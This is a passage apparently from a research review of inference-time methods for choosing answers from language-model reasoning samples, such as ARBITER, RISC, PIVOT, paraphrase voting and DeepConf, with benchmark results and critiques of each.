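$$\Delta = \log\frac{b_2+1}{b_1+1} + r_f\,\log\frac{f_2+1}{f_1+1} + r_g\,\log\frac{g_2+1}{g_1+1}$$

Here $b$, $f$ and $g$ count the ordinary, framed and guided solutions, with a subscript of 1 for the majority answer and 2 for the challenger. Adding 1 to each count prevents a zero from making a ratio infinite. The weights $r_f$ and $r_g$ are the shares of framed and guided attempts that end in either of the two answers, so a source counts for less when more of its attempts end in other answers. ARBITER switches to the challenger only if $\Delta$ is positive.

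In the paper's worked example, the majority answer leads by 18 votes to 4:

| Evidence | Majority answer | Challenger | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary solutions | 18 | 4 | −1.335 |
| Framed solutions | 8 | 13 | +0.442 |
| Guided solutions | 0 | 4 | +1.609 |
| Sum | | | +0.716 |

The sum is positive, so the challenger wins. The appendix sets both weights to 1 in this example. Under the normal rule, if the 21 framed solutions in the table came from 24 attempts, $r_f$ would be 0.875 and the sum would fall slightly, to 0.66.

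The four guided solutions determine the outcome. A log ratio depends more on the proportion of solutions favoring each answer than on their number, so a 4–0 split can outweigh an 18–4 one. If one guided solution had reached the majority answer, the sum would have been −0.2 and the majority answer would have won.

Bayes' rule justifies adding log ratios when the pieces of evidence are independent. Here they are not independent evidence about the truth, because they all come from one model and can repeat the same misreading. ARBITER acknowledges this and does not interpret the score as a probability.

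### What ARBITER gains

The developers tested the method on three models and three benchmarks. The third benchmark, MMLU-HS-Math, consists of 270 multiple-choice questions in high-school mathematics. Each cell shows the accuracy of majority voting, the accuracy of ARBITER, and the net number of questions gained:

| Model | GSM8K | MMLU-HS-Math | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 91.81% → 92.65% (+11) | 78.52% → 80.00% (+4) | 51.60% → 54.60% (+15) |
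| Qwen3-4B | 94.54% → 94.84% (+4) | 94.81% → 95.19% (+1) | 69.20% → 69.20% (0) |
| Phi-4 | 96.13% → 96.44% (+4) | 92.59% → 93.70% (+3) | 73.00% → 73.20% (+1) |

Across all nine combinations, ARBITER changed 168 answers. It corrected 78 wrong answers, made 35 right answers wrong, and replaced 55 wrong answers with other wrong answers. The net gain of 43 questions is about 16% of what a perfect choice between the top two answers would have added, and 30 of the 43 came from Llama. Single results, such as Qwen3-4B's nine corrections and five new errors on GSM8K, could easily be chance, but the pooled count is harder to attribute to chance.

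The abstract reports a larger improvement for Llama on MMLU-HS-Math, from about 78% to about 82%, and describes this as 22% of the available headroom. The version in the table reached only 80%. The higher figure apparently includes an optional score computed from hidden states, the internal numbers a model produces as it processes text. That score added one to three points on this benchmark, and across the experiments the larger additions came from versions tuned on questions with known answers. The 22% also depends on how many candidates the oracle has. A four-point gain would be about 32% of the gap to an oracle with two candidates and 20% of the gap to one with five.

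ARBITER more than doubles the number of solutions the model writes. But on GSM8K, voting over 56 ordinary samples was no more accurate than voting over 24 for any of the three models, so extra sampling alone does not explain the gains there.

### Corrections that made accuracy worse

ARBITER's developers tried many ways to fix wrong majorities more directly before settling on this cautious rule, and they published the failures. Most of the tests used Qwen3-4B on GSM8K. The last two rows cover only questions on which the samples disagreed, and the starting figures vary slightly because the tests used different runs.

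| Correction | Majority vote | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| The model reviews its own solutions | 94.69% | 93.10% |
| Extra solutions for 593 ambiguous questions join the vote | 94.77% | 94.24% |
| The model compares two readings, solves again, and the new answer replaces the vote | 94.54% | 85.82% |
| Guided solutions replace the vote | 94.54% | 81.65% |
| The model reads the competing traces and solves again | 76.96% | 70.87% |
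| The model reads summaries of the competing solutions and solves again | 74.71% | 63–67% |

Much of the damage from overturning the majority arises because the majority is right far more often than the challenger. On GSM8K, the majority was wrong and the challenger right on 36 questions, while the majority was right and the challenger wrong on 680. A method that wrongly overturns more than about 5% of those 680 loses more than it could gain by fixing all 36. When the guided solutions, which decided the worked example above, replaced the vote outright, they corrected six answers and made 176 correct answers wrong. ARBITER can use them only because the original vote limits their influence.

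The replacement answers were also poor. In one experiment, only 5 of 362 answers proposed by a review would have corrected a wrong majority. Summaries did worse than full traces, perhaps because they left out the details that separated right solutions from wrong ones.

The failures of the scoring methods are the most relevant to the debate about stability. The developers tried ranking basins by the coherence of their traces, patterns in the hidden states, and the robustness of their answers. The robustness score sometimes eliminated correct answers with strong support. A network trained on the relationships between basins learned their structure, but its scores did not track which basin was correct. The developers concluded that such signals "often measure self-consistency rather than correctness".

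The same kind of information was more useful for judging when a majority vote might be wrong. A network trained on the traces ranked questions by that risk, and on the half it ranked as less risky, the majority was right 98.8% of the time, compared with 94.2% overall. An application could use such a ranking to decide when to decline to answer or pass a question to a person, although the ranking does not supply a better answer.

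### Bringing in different evidence

A method that chooses among existing samples can select the correct answer only if the model has sampled it. In Ma and Zhang's experiment, when the majority answer was wrong, the correct answer appeared among the 16 responses in only 43% of cases, so no selector could have recovered it in the other 57%.

They therefore tested ways to produce new answers, overriding the vote only when enough of eight further attempts agreed on a different answer. More reasoning from the same model rarely helped. When at least five attempts had to agree, the new attempts overrode fewer than 5% of the wrong majorities. They confirmed the mistake in 31% of cases and mostly scattered across different answers in the rest. Overall accuracy rose by 0.7 percentage points. When at least seven had to agree, the new attempts never overrode the vote.

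Ma and Zhang got better results by asking the model to write code that computes the answer, running the code, and comparing the outputs. When six of the eight programs had to agree, this method corrected 2.6 answers per 100 questions and made no correct answer wrong. The programs confirmed a wrong majority answer much less often than further reasoning did. Their main weakness was that many produced no usable output.

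Running the code may matter because the computer's arithmetic does not repeat the model's systematic errors. A small test with gpt-oss-20b supports this. When the model predicted what its programs would print, the predictions never overrode the vote, while running the same programs raised accuracy by 3.3 points. But the overrides from running the programs involved only five distinct questions, and a program can still run correctly and give a wrong answer if the model misread the problem.

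A second model can also supply different evidence, although the benefit may come just from using a better model. The accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model rose from 69.6% to 83.6% with Qwen3-30B as a helper, but a vote over the helper's eight responses alone scored 84.0%.

### Learning to rank the candidates

ARBITER applies a fixed formula. Marina, Moskovskiy and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking*, instead trained a small ranking model on questions with known answers, leaving the language model itself unchanged. Their method, RISC, gives each candidate answer a score from five features:

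- the length of the answer
- its votes as a fraction of the leading answer's votes
- the distance between its meaning and the average meaning of all the sampled answers
- how far the least coherent step in its traces strays from the rest of the trace
- how many intermediate points its traces have in common

The training method, LambdaRank, compares pairs of candidates for the same question. It adjusts the ranker most for pairs where swapping the two would most improve the whole ranking.

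In one of their examples, Llama-3.1-8B was asked who wrote the novel *Intensity*. It answered Stephen King 47 times out of 99 and Dean Koontz, the right answer, 42 times. King was also closer to the average meaning of the answers, so the third feature favors the same wrong answer as the vote. The ranker would choose Koontz only if its other features outweighed both.

With 99 samples, RISC's accuracy was higher than majority voting's by a relative 6.8% on PopQA (factual questions), 8.0% on HotpotQA (questions that require combining several facts), and 3.6% on MATH-500, or roughly two or three percentage points each. The reduction in computation was larger. On PopQA, RISC was more accurate with 18 samples than voting was with 99. Even so, RISC often failed to pick a correct answer that was among the samples.

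Rankers trained on other subjects did not transfer well to mathematics. On MATH-500, averaged over different numbers of samples, a ranker trained on MATH-500 scored 59.8%, while one trained on PopQA scored 52.4% and one trained on HotpotQA scored 49.9%. The features that mark a right answer evidently differ between subjects, so a ranker needs labeled examples close to its intended use.

The feature for shared intermediate points comes closest to measuring stable reasoning, but its effect differed between datasets. On HotpotQA, the ranker scored popular answers lower when their traces had little in common. On MATH-500, it scored answers higher when the model had reached them by different routes, which fits Wang and colleagues' original argument for voting. The feature also partly duplicates the vote count, because it adds up shared points over every trace that reaches an answer. This may be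 why removing either feature made little difference on MATH-500, while removing both lowered accuracy by 5.7%.

Related work applies the same idea to debates between several models. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) uses how the debate unfolded, as well as the final votes, to determine when to accept a minority answer.

### Stability along a trace

*The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues at Apple, 2026) measured stability within single traces. The researchers regenerated the ending from many points along a trace and recorded how often the model returned to the trace's own final answer. The resulting curve shows when the answer became settled. Some wrong answers had curves similar to those of correct answers, and a model could be committed to a wrong answer early in its reasoning. The paper presents example curves from two small Qwen models on AIME questions, with no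 average over many problems, so it shows that stable mistakes occur along a trace but not how common they are.

Stability tends to rise along any trace, right or wrong, which partly explains how this view can be consistent with the finding that right answers are more reproducible in prefix consistency tests. Bachmann and colleagues proved that the chance of a correct ending, averaged over all traces that end correctly, never falls from one token to the next. The proof doesn't require the answer to be correct, so the chance of ending in a particular mistake also never falls when averaged over all traces that end in that mistake.

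For example, suppose 40% of continuations from a prefix end in the wrong answer 26. The next token is equally likely to raise that share to 60% or lower it to 20%. Of the traces that go on to end in 26, three quarters took the token that raised the share, so their average stability after this step is 50%. The average rose from 40% only because it includes just the traces that ended in 26. A rising stability curve is therefore no evidence that an answer is right.

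Individual curves also fluctuate widely around the average. Bachmann and colleagues divided correct traces from six models on the 2024 AIME into 20 parts. Depending on the model, the chance of success never fell by more than ten percentage points from one part to the next in only 15% to 45% of the traces. In up to 41% of the traces, it fell by at least 30 points at some stage, often because the model had tried an approach that failed. A single cut may fall during such an attempt in a correct trace but just after a wrong trace has settled.

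The other part of the explanation is that a low average can include a few very stable mistakes. Suppose every right answer in a collection reappears 66% of the time. A fifth of the wrong answers are systematic misreadings that reappear 90% of the time, and the rest are scattered slips that reappear 10% of the time. Wrong answers then reappear 26% of the time on average, less often than right ones, yet the most stable answers are all wrong. Choosing the most stable answer would work well on questions where the model's errors are slips, but it would select the wrong answer wherever the model misreads the question.

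## The view that an unstable answer calls for restating the problem

ARBITER deals with a possible misreading by having the model work through competing readings of the same text. Other researchers reword the problem without changing its meaning and have the model solve the new version.

Restating a problem can test whether an answer is stable, and it can also remedy an unstable one, because new wording may lead the model to an answer it rarely reaches from the old wording. Researchers who favor this approach take disagreement among samples as a sign that the model has trouble with the current wording and that a new version will help more than another vote.

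### How wording changes the answer distribution

A model's answer distribution depends on the exact text of the prompt. A paraphrase means the same thing to a person but consists of different tokens, so the model's probabilities differ from the first word of its trace onward. Nothing in the sampling procedure forces the answer distributions for the two wordings to match.

*Paraphrase and Solve* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from GPT-3.5. Jenna has four roommates, the electricity bill is $100 a month, and the question asks how much each roommate pays per year. Five people share the bill, so the answer is $240. GPT-3.5 answered $300, the result of dividing by four, in 80% of its samples and $240 in 15%. With a paraphrase in which Jenna shares an apartment with "4 other people", 95% of the samples were correct.

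Paraphrasing a problem can also make correct answers less likely. When the researchers had GPT-3.5 paraphrase GSM8K problems, the share of correct samples rose by more than 25 percentage points for 11.7% of the paraphrases and fell by more than 25 points for 13%.

These gains and losses can cancel out in an average. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, tested 13 models on paraphrases that had passed two automatic checks for equivalent meaning. They used deterministic decoding, so random sampling could not explain the differences. Average accuracy changed by at most 7.3 points on any benchmark. But GPT-4.1, which solved 94% of the GSM8K problems in their original wording, answered some versions correctly and others incorrectly for 15% of the problems. Larger models and models that reasoned at length were more stable, but both groups still gave some inconsistent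 answers.

### Voting across paraphrases

Zhou, Zhu and colleagues proposed a method called SCoP, short for Self-Consistency-over-Paraphrases. The model writes $K$ paraphrases of a problem and solves each one $N/K$ times, and a majority vote over all $N$ answers decides. Because $N$ stays fixed at 40, any improvement over ordinary voting comes from the variety of wordings and not from extra samples. GPT-3.5 scored as follows:

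| Method | GSM8K | AQuA (algebra) | MATH (competitions) | MMLU (mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voting on the original wording | 76.3% | 66.9% | 59.0% | 52.8% |
| SCoP with one paraphrase | 72.2% | 63.4% | 55.0% | 48.4% |
| SCoP with eight paraphrases | 79.3% | 68.1% | 59.5% | 55.6% |

Using a single paraphrase lowered accuracy on all four benchmarks, while using eight raised it slightly, by nine questions out of 300 on GSM8K. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues explain the difference by saying that good paraphrases tend to concentrate the samples on the right answer, while bad ones mostly scatter them over different wrong answers, which have little effect on the vote.

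*Multidimensional Consistency Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (Lai, Zhang and Nissim, 2025) extended the idea to the order of the worked examples in a prompt and to the language of the problem. Answers varied least with the order of the examples and most with the language. When Qwen2.5-7B solved only its own rewritten version of each MATH-500 problem, its accuracy fell from 63.6% to 57.2%. The researchers read some of the rewrites and found that they had lost information. A vote across the original and four rewriting procedures reached 72.4%. The baseline was a single greedy answer, so some of the gain probably came from voting alone.

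Faghih and colleagues report less encouraging results. On two mathematics benchmarks, voting across all versions of a problem was more accurate than using the original wording alone in only 3 of 26 combinations of model and benchmark. They took one answer per version, whereas SCoP takes several, and most of their models were newer than GPT-3.5, but their results still show that mixing in paraphrases by default does not reliably help.

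### How PIVOT decides whether to rewrite

Lin, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *When to Vote, When to Rewrite*, therefore restate a problem only when its answers are unstable. Their method, PIVOT, works as follows:

1. The model solves the original problem twice. If the answers agree, PIVOT returns that answer.
2. If they disagree, the model solves the problem two more times. If the new pair agrees, PIVOT takes a vote over all four answers. The new pair always wins, because the first two answers differ from each other.
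3. If the second pair also disagrees, the model rewrites the problem, solves the new version once, and returns the result without a further vote.

The chance of agreement depends on how concentrated the answer distribution is. Two independent samples both give answer $a$ with probability $p(a \mid x)^2$, so the probability that they agree on any answer is

$$A = \sum_a p(a \mid x)^2$$

A rewrite requires two disagreements in a row, which have a probability of $(1-A)^2$. Consider one problem where the model splits 90% to 10% between two answers, and another where it splits 40%, 30% and 30% among three:

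| | 90%, 10% | 40%, 30%, 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Two samples agree ($A$) | 0.81 + 0.01 = 82% | 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.09 = 34% |
| PIVOT stops at the second check | 0.18 × 0.82 = 15% | 0.66 × 0.34 = 22% |
| PIVOT rewrites the problem | 0.18² = 3% | 0.66² = 44% |
| Average number of texts the model writes | 2.4 | 4.2 |

The checks separate the two problems fairly well and use little compute. But PIVOT still accepts an answer to the second problem 56% of the time, and the accepted answer is the model's most likely answer in only 47% of those cases (0.16 divided by 0.34).

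The more serious weakness is that PIVOT restates a problem when the model's answers are unstable, so it can miss problems that the model consistently misreads. On the problem about Jenna's electricity bill, 80% of GPT-3.5's samples gave the wrong answer, $300, and a paraphrase fixed the mistake. PIVOT would restate that problem only about 11% of the time, and would nearly always return $300 otherwise. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that stable wrong answers can pass the checks.

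### What PIVOT gains

The main experiments covered seven mathematics benchmarks and three models of 4 or 8 billion parameters. Every method could use at most six generations per problem, with a rewrite counting as one. The table gives average accuracy when each generation could run to about 8,000 tokens (8K) or 16,000 (16K):

| Model | Token limit | Single sample | Majority voting | PIVOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
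| Qwen3-8B | 8K | 61.3% | 68.9% | 75.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 8K | 60.4% | 68.0% | 73.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 8K | 60.4% | 66.2% | 69.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 16K | 76.2% | 79.6% | 83.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 16K | 77.1% | 81.0% | 83.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16K | 65.2% | 71.6% | 73.9% |

PIVOT also used about half as many tokens as voting over six samples, because it often stopped after two. It scored higher than SCoP, but the six-generation limit left SCoP with only one paraphrase, the setting that had lowered accuracy in its developers' tests.

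The best evidence for rewriting selectively is that the better strategy depends on whether the answers are stable. Lin and colleagues sorted problems by how Qwen3-8B's answers behaved in the checks, then generated fresh answers to compare the strategies within each group:

| Benchmark | First pair agreed: vote | First pair agreed: rewrite | Both pairs disagreed: one new sample | Both pairs disagreed: vote | Both pairs disagreed: rewrite |
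|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OlympiadBench | 65.4% | 61.1% | 4.1% | 4.1% | 27.8% |
| Gaokao (Chinese college entrance exam) | 88.0% | 85.8% | 20.0% | 28.0% | 58.0% |
| MATH-500 | 96.1% | 93.4% | 33.3% | 39.7% | 68.3% |

Rewriting the problem lowered the score by a few points when the first pair had agreed, but scored 24 to 30 points higher than voting when both pairs had disagreed. One solution of the rewritten problem also did far better than one new sample of the original wording, so a lucky extra attempt does not explain the gain.

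Lin and colleagues also tested whether disagreement was useful for choosing which problems to rewrite. They kept the number of rewrites the same but chose the problems at random, and average accuracy on the three benchmarks fell from 79.3% to 72.6%.

Rewriting the problem can also produce correct answers that no selector could have picked from samples of the original wording. With the 8K limit, PIVOT scored 61.9% on OlympiadBench, while always picking the best of six such samples would have scored 59.5%. The differences on the other two benchmarks were smaller.

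The method can also be applied to programming, where two programs count as agreeing if they give the same output on the examples in the problem. It raised Qwen3-8B's average on programming problems only slightly, from 74.2% with voting to 75.6%.

### The token limit and the small benchmarks

Much of PIVOT's advantage at 8K may come from the limit. Doubling the limit raised Qwen3-8B's single-sample accuracy by 14.9 points, to 76.2%, slightly higher than PIVOT's score at 8K. Many of the errors at 8K therefore probably came from traces that were cut off. A cut-off trace may contain no final answer or only a provisional one, so two of them can look like a disagreement about the problem when in fact the model hasn't finished. Rewriting the problem could then help by leading to a shorter solution.

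Results on the larger benchmarks fit this explanation. With Qwen3-8B, the lead over majority voting on the 675 problems of OlympiadBench shrank from 11.2 points at 8K to 2.6 at 16K. On MATH-500 it shrank from 5.2 points to 1.3. The comparison of voting and rewriting in the table above also used the 8K limit, so its very large differences may not hold at a higher limit.

The way Lin and colleagues averaged the results also matters. Each benchmark counts equally, so the two AIME sets, with 30 problems each, have twice the combined weight of GSM8K's 1,319. At 16K, PIVOT solved about seven more AIME problems than voting did, and those seven account for roughly 80% of Qwen3-8B's average gain. Across the other five benchmarks the mean gain was 1.1 points. If every problem counted equally, the lead over voting would be about 4 points at 8K and 1 point at 16K. (That calculation has its own bias,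 because nearly half of the problems would come from GSM8K, where Qwen3-8B is already right about 95% of the time.)

Chance is unlikely to explain the whole effect. At 16K, PIVOT did better than voting in 18 of 21 model-benchmark combinations, tied in two and did worse in one. PIVOT probably helps these models, but by much less than the 6.9 points in the headline comparison.

### A control for the format of the answers

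Gains from rewording can also come from another change made at the same time. Zheng and Kurban (2026), in *It's the Decoding Format, Not the Perturbation*, found a clear case in vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They tested Perturbation-Grounded Selection, a visual version of reframing that crops the image, masks part of the background or changes the brightness, and then favors answers the model repeats for the altered images.

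For each question, the model first wrote eight answers with step-by-step reasoning about the original image. It then gave 24 short answers, without reasoning, about six altered versions of the image. On TextVQA, a benchmark for reading text in images, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 54.4% with a majority vote over the eight reasoned answers and 86.2% with the selection method.

The two methods differed in more than the images, since only one used short answers. Zheng and Kurban therefore added a control that also collected 24 short answers, but about the unaltered image, and took a vote over all 32 answers. The control scored 87.6%, so the 31.8-point gain had come from the short answers, and altering the image added nothing. On the other three benchmarks, the selection method and the control scored within 1.4 points of each other. Altering the images also gave no clear advantage with a second model,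 LLaVA-OneVision-7B.

Support for an answer usually fell when the researchers altered the images to remove the part that contained the evidence. But the size of the drop did not predict on which questions the method would beat the control, so it was of little use for choosing answers.

The audit covered two 7-billion-parameter models and changes to images, so it does not refute PIVOT, which uses the same reasoning prompt for the original and the rewritten problem. But it shows how large an effect an uncontrolled difference can have. A corresponding check of PIVOT would compare trace lengths before and after rewriting, and repeat the comparison on unstable problems with a limit high enough for nearly every trace to finish.

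### Rewrites that change the meaning

Reframing works as a test only if the new version of the problem has the same answer as the original. One of the failed paraphrases in the SCoP experiments changed the answer. In the original problem, Howie wants one vanilla and one chocolate cupcake for each of 27 people, so he needs 54. The paraphrase mentions both flavors but doesn't say that everyone gets one of each. The share of samples answering 54 fell from 80% to 25%, and the most common answer became 27, which is reasonable given the new text.

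Restating a problem can change its meaning, so a model that reads carefully may change its answer. A test that treats the two versions as equivalent would count that as instability, and would count a model as stable if it overlooked the difference and kept its old answer.

Thomas and Thomas (2026), in *FormInv*, measured how much such errors matter. They had GPT-4o reword true mathematical theorems and audited 15 rewordings of connecting phrases such as "if and only if". Seven were wrong, so models that rejected them were right. These rewordings typically turned a one-way statement into a two-way one, an error that would change "every multiple of 4 is even" to "a number is even exactly when it is a multiple of 4".

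They then checked MathCheck, a published benchmark that includes reworded problems, by looking for rewordings that most models failed although they had solved the original. They flagged four faulty rewordings in 129 groups. Removing those four moved GPT-4o from second to fourth of the four models compared, because it had given the expected answers to the faulty rewordings.

Error rates vary with the kind of rewrite. *Harder Is Better* (2026) reports that 97% to 99% of rewritten mathematics questions still had the original answer, based on checks of 100 questions from each of three categories. If a test used five independent rewrites per problem, a 3% error rate would leave about 14% of problems with at least one faulty version.

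However, faulty rewrites do not account for all of the sensitivity to wording. After excluding the items they had flagged, Thomas and Thomas looked at 43 theorems that every model had judged correctly in the original form. At least one valid rewording changed the answer for 4.7% of them with DeepSeek V3 and 41.9% with Claude Haiku 4.5. Most of these changes persisted when the researchers sampled each version eight times.

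When the rewrite is used as a remedy, an error in it affects the answer more directly, because PIVOT solves the new version once and never compares it with the original. In one of Lin and colleagues' examples, 50 people join a football club, 60 join a table tennis club and 70 join at least one. The question asks how likely a football player is to also play table tennis. The model's rewrite kept the question but removed all three numbers. The model then made up its own and answered one third instead of 0.8.

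PIVOT normally prompts the model to shorten the problem, which makes this kind of mistake more likely. Lin and colleagues also tried prompting the model to keep every detail and make implicit conditions explicit. On unstable OlympiadBench problems, this reduced the share of rewrites that turned a right answer into a wrong one from 2.8% to 1.4%. The share that corrected a wrong answer stayed at about 30%, so most of the benefit does not depend on shortening the problem.

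### Reversing the question

Some errors can persist even when the question is paraphrased accurately. If a model tends to answer "no" to a certain kind of question, it may answer "no" to every paraphrase and appear stable. Reversing the comparison in the question exposes this bias, because the correct answer must change.

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, ran this test on 4,834 pairs of questions of the form "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?". They sampled ten answers to each question. A pair counted as a failure only if three conditions held:

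- accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points
- the model leaned toward "yes" or "no" across similar questions
- the question it did worse on was the one whose correct answer went against that leaning

GPT-4o mini failed on 13.5% of the pairs, DeepSeek R1 on 0.37%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking on 0.04%, or two pairs. These models are more than a year old, and the low rates for the reasoning models suggest that the problem was already much smaller in them.

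A model can produce convincing-looking traces for contradictory answers. Asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, Gemini 2.5 Flash reasoned correctly from the hemispheres and answered "no" in 198 of 200 samples. When the researchers reversed the question, it answered "no" in 126 of 200. One of those 126 traces included the argument that "south of" has no practical meaning for places on different continents.

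Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that the model sometimes leans toward an answer first and then writes reasoning to justify it. They support this with evidence that the model's internal activity partly encoded the bias before the reasoning began. They also acknowledge that a different word order may instead lead the model to recall different facts. On either explanation, a model can give the same answer each time it is asked one form of a question and still contradict that answer when the question is reversed.

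### Text around the problem

A model's reasoning can also change when only the text around the problem changes. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) gave five reasoning models the same problems alone, after a long passage of Shakespeare, after an unrelated exchange with a user, or together with a second problem. The added text usually shortened the reasoning, by up to 74%.

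The effect on accuracy varied. On GPQA Diamond, the four-option science test, Gemini 3 Flash wrote 74% less after an unrelated exchange but lost only about one point of accuracy. After the Shakespeare passage, gpt-oss-120b wrote 66% less and its accuracy fell from 78.3% to 57.6%. In a closer study of 30 olympiad problems, two models lost the most accuracy on the medium and hard ones.

Most of the missing text came from the checking that follows a first answer. In traces from Qwen3-32B on MATH-500, the part before the first candidate answer was 12% shorter after the Shakespeare passage, and the part after it was 36% shorter. Rodionov and colleagues also removed the last 64 tokens from nearly finished traces and had the model continue them with or without irrelevant text before the problem. The model ended its reasoning within the next 64 tokens in 46% of cases with 16,000 tokens of irrelevant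 text and in 21% without it.

The irrelevant text can also make an answer appear more settled, because it raises the confidence the model reports in the same reasoning. Qwen3-32B rated its confidence in traces it had written without any added text. It gave the highest rating to 62% of them in the original setting and to 90% when the long passage preceded the problem.

Removing that text can help even after the model has written a full trace. Rodionov and colleagues took traces written after the Shakespeare passage and added a sentence telling the model to check everything again. Gemma 4 31B then scored 68.3% on olympiad problems with the passage still in place and 71.8% after it was removed, close to the model's 72.7% on the problems alone.

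## The view that continuations should be scored while they are being written

Majority voting, prefix consistency and PIVOT all need finished traces, which can be very long. In *Deep Think with Confidence* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model wrote about 23,000 tokens per trace on AIME problems, so a vote over 512 traces took about 12 million tokens per problem.

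A fourth group of researchers tries to judge continuations before they end, so that the model uses its tokens on the promising ones. They base these judgments on the model's certainty about its next words, the similarity of different openings, the model's hidden states, or a second model's evaluation. Most assume that good continuations differ from bad ones early on.

### Measuring certainty

*Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty* (2025) introduced a measure of how far a model's next-token probabilities are from an even spread. For a text $y$ of $n$ tokens and a vocabulary of $V$ tokens,

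$$\text{self-certainty} = -\frac{1}{nV}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{V}\log\big(V\,p(j \mid x, y_{<i})\big)$$

If a vocabulary has only four tokens and each has a probability of 25%, the score at that position is 0. Probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% give 0.12, while 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% give 2.08. The score measures how certain the model is about the next token, so a model can score highly while doing the wrong calculation.

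The paper argues that an average over the whole text can still reveal an early mistake, because the model also becomes less certain about the steps that follow it. Fu and colleagues object that an average can hide a short stretch in which the reasoning breaks down. Their method, DeepConf, scores each token by the $k$ most probable candidates at its position, averages the scores within a sliding window $G$, and looks for the worst window:

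$$C_i = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log P_i(j), \qquad C_G = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{t \in G} C_t, \qquad C_{\text{least}} = \min_G C_G$$

A high $C_i$ means high confidence, because the runner-up tokens have tiny probabilities. Suppose one trace scores 14 in each of five windows, and another scores 17, 17, 6, 17 and 17. The second trace has the higher average, 14.8, but its lowest window scores 6, so DeepConf ranks the first trace higher.

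### Stopping unsure traces

DeepConf can filter finished traces or stop them as the model writes. To stop them early, it first has the model finish 16 traces for each problem and records the lowest confidence in any window of each trace. The strict version sets the threshold so that 10% of these traces stay above it, and the lenient version so that 90% do. Any later trace ends as soon as one of its windows falls below the threshold. DeepConf takes a vote over the surviving traces, weighted by confidence, and stops sampling when one answer has 95% of the weight or after 512 traces.

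Fu and colleagues tested this on four sets of 30 competition mathematics problems. The table averages their results for the strict version:

| Model | Majority voting | DeepConf, strict | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B | 83.0% | 87.5% | 70% |
| Qwen3-32B | 80.4% | 81.7% | 55% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 92.6% | 92.6% | 78% |

The savings are large, but some come from the 95% rule, which ordinary voting could also use. DeepSeek-8B still needed about 2.6 million tokens per problem on the 2024 AIME. The accuracy gains came mostly from the smallest model.

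Filtering can also remove traces that reach the right answer. On problems from HMMT, a university-run mathematics tournament, Fu and colleagues kept the 10% of finished traces with the highest confidence at the end. DeepSeek-8B's accuracy rose from 69.6% to 83.9%, but gpt-oss-120b's fell from 92.9% to 88.9%. Fu and colleagues attribute such losses to overconfidence in wrong answers, which they call a key limitation.

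DeepConf's charts show that correct traces are more confident, but they combine traces from 30 problems, so some of the difference may only be between easy problems and hard ones. Iwase and colleagues found that DeepConf often did about as well as guessing when the traces came from a single hard science problem. *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026) evaluated both reasoning quality and answers for nine open models on six benchmarks. Choosing the most confident traces improved reasoning quality in some cases and lowered it in others.

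A strict confidence threshold may end a trace just as a correction begins. Fu and colleagues observed that confidence drops around words such as "wait" and "however", which they associate with disrupted reasoning, but models also produce those words when correcting a mistake.

### Choosing each step

Legrand, Kardos and colleagues (2026), in *Improving reasoning at inference time via uncertainty minimisation*, used self-certainty to build a single trace. At each step, the model generates two, four or eight versions of the next thought, usually a passage that ends at a blank line. The software adds the version with the highest average self-certainty to the trace, then repeats this for up to 40 steps. The method doesn't need a vote, so it also works for open-ended questions.

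The experiments used Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.2 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters on MATH-500 and on 100 GSM8K problems in English and Danish. The method usually did better than greedy decoding, and it matched or exceeded majority voting in many comparisons with similar token budgets. In Danish, it made one small Qwen model up to four times as accurate as greedy decoding did. The tested models are far smaller than current reasoning models and write much shorter traces.

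Legrand and colleagues also found that correct traces settle early. Among ordinary greedy traces, those that ended correctly had higher self-certainty from the first steps. In traces built by selection, they measured how much the chosen step's self-certainty exceeded that of the other candidates. This gap was similar at first in correct and incorrect traces, then shrank faster in the correct ones. After the first few steps, the candidates in a correct trace had about equal self-certainty, which Legrand and colleagues interpret as early commitment to a plan.

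Another explanation is that the correct traces came from easier problems. Traces that finished within 5 to 10 steps were more likely to be correct, while incorrect ones often continued to the limit.

A further experiment tested when selection helps by varying the number of steps it covered. At each of those steps, a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters chose among 16 candidates. Accuracy on 100 MATH-500 problems was highest when selection covered only the first one to five steps, and it fell when selection continued throughout. In a ten-step trace, selecting for three steps requires writing 55 steps in total, compared with 160 for selecting at every step.

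This supports spending extra computation early, but it also counts against using certainty as a general guide. If the most certain step were usually the best one, choosing it later in the trace should not make the result worse. Legrand and colleagues suggest that repeated selection favors brittle or degenerate reasoning. For example, text that repeats an earlier point is easy to predict, so it would score well.

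### Finishing the largest group of openings

A method called PoLR looks for agreement between openings instead of certainty within them. Jindal, Akuthota and colleagues (2026), in *The Path of Least Resistance*, describe the procedure, a form of prefix consensus:

1. The model writes up to 51 openings of 256 tokens each.
2. The software groups openings that use similar words, giving more weight to words that are rare in the other openings.
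3. The model finishes every opening in the largest group and discards the rest.
4. The finished traces take a majority vote.

With $N$ openings of length $\ell_p$, full traces of length $\ell_f$, and $K$ openings in the largest group, the fraction of tokens saved is

$$\eta = 1 - \frac{N\ell_p + K(\ell_f - \ell_p)}{N\ell_f}$$

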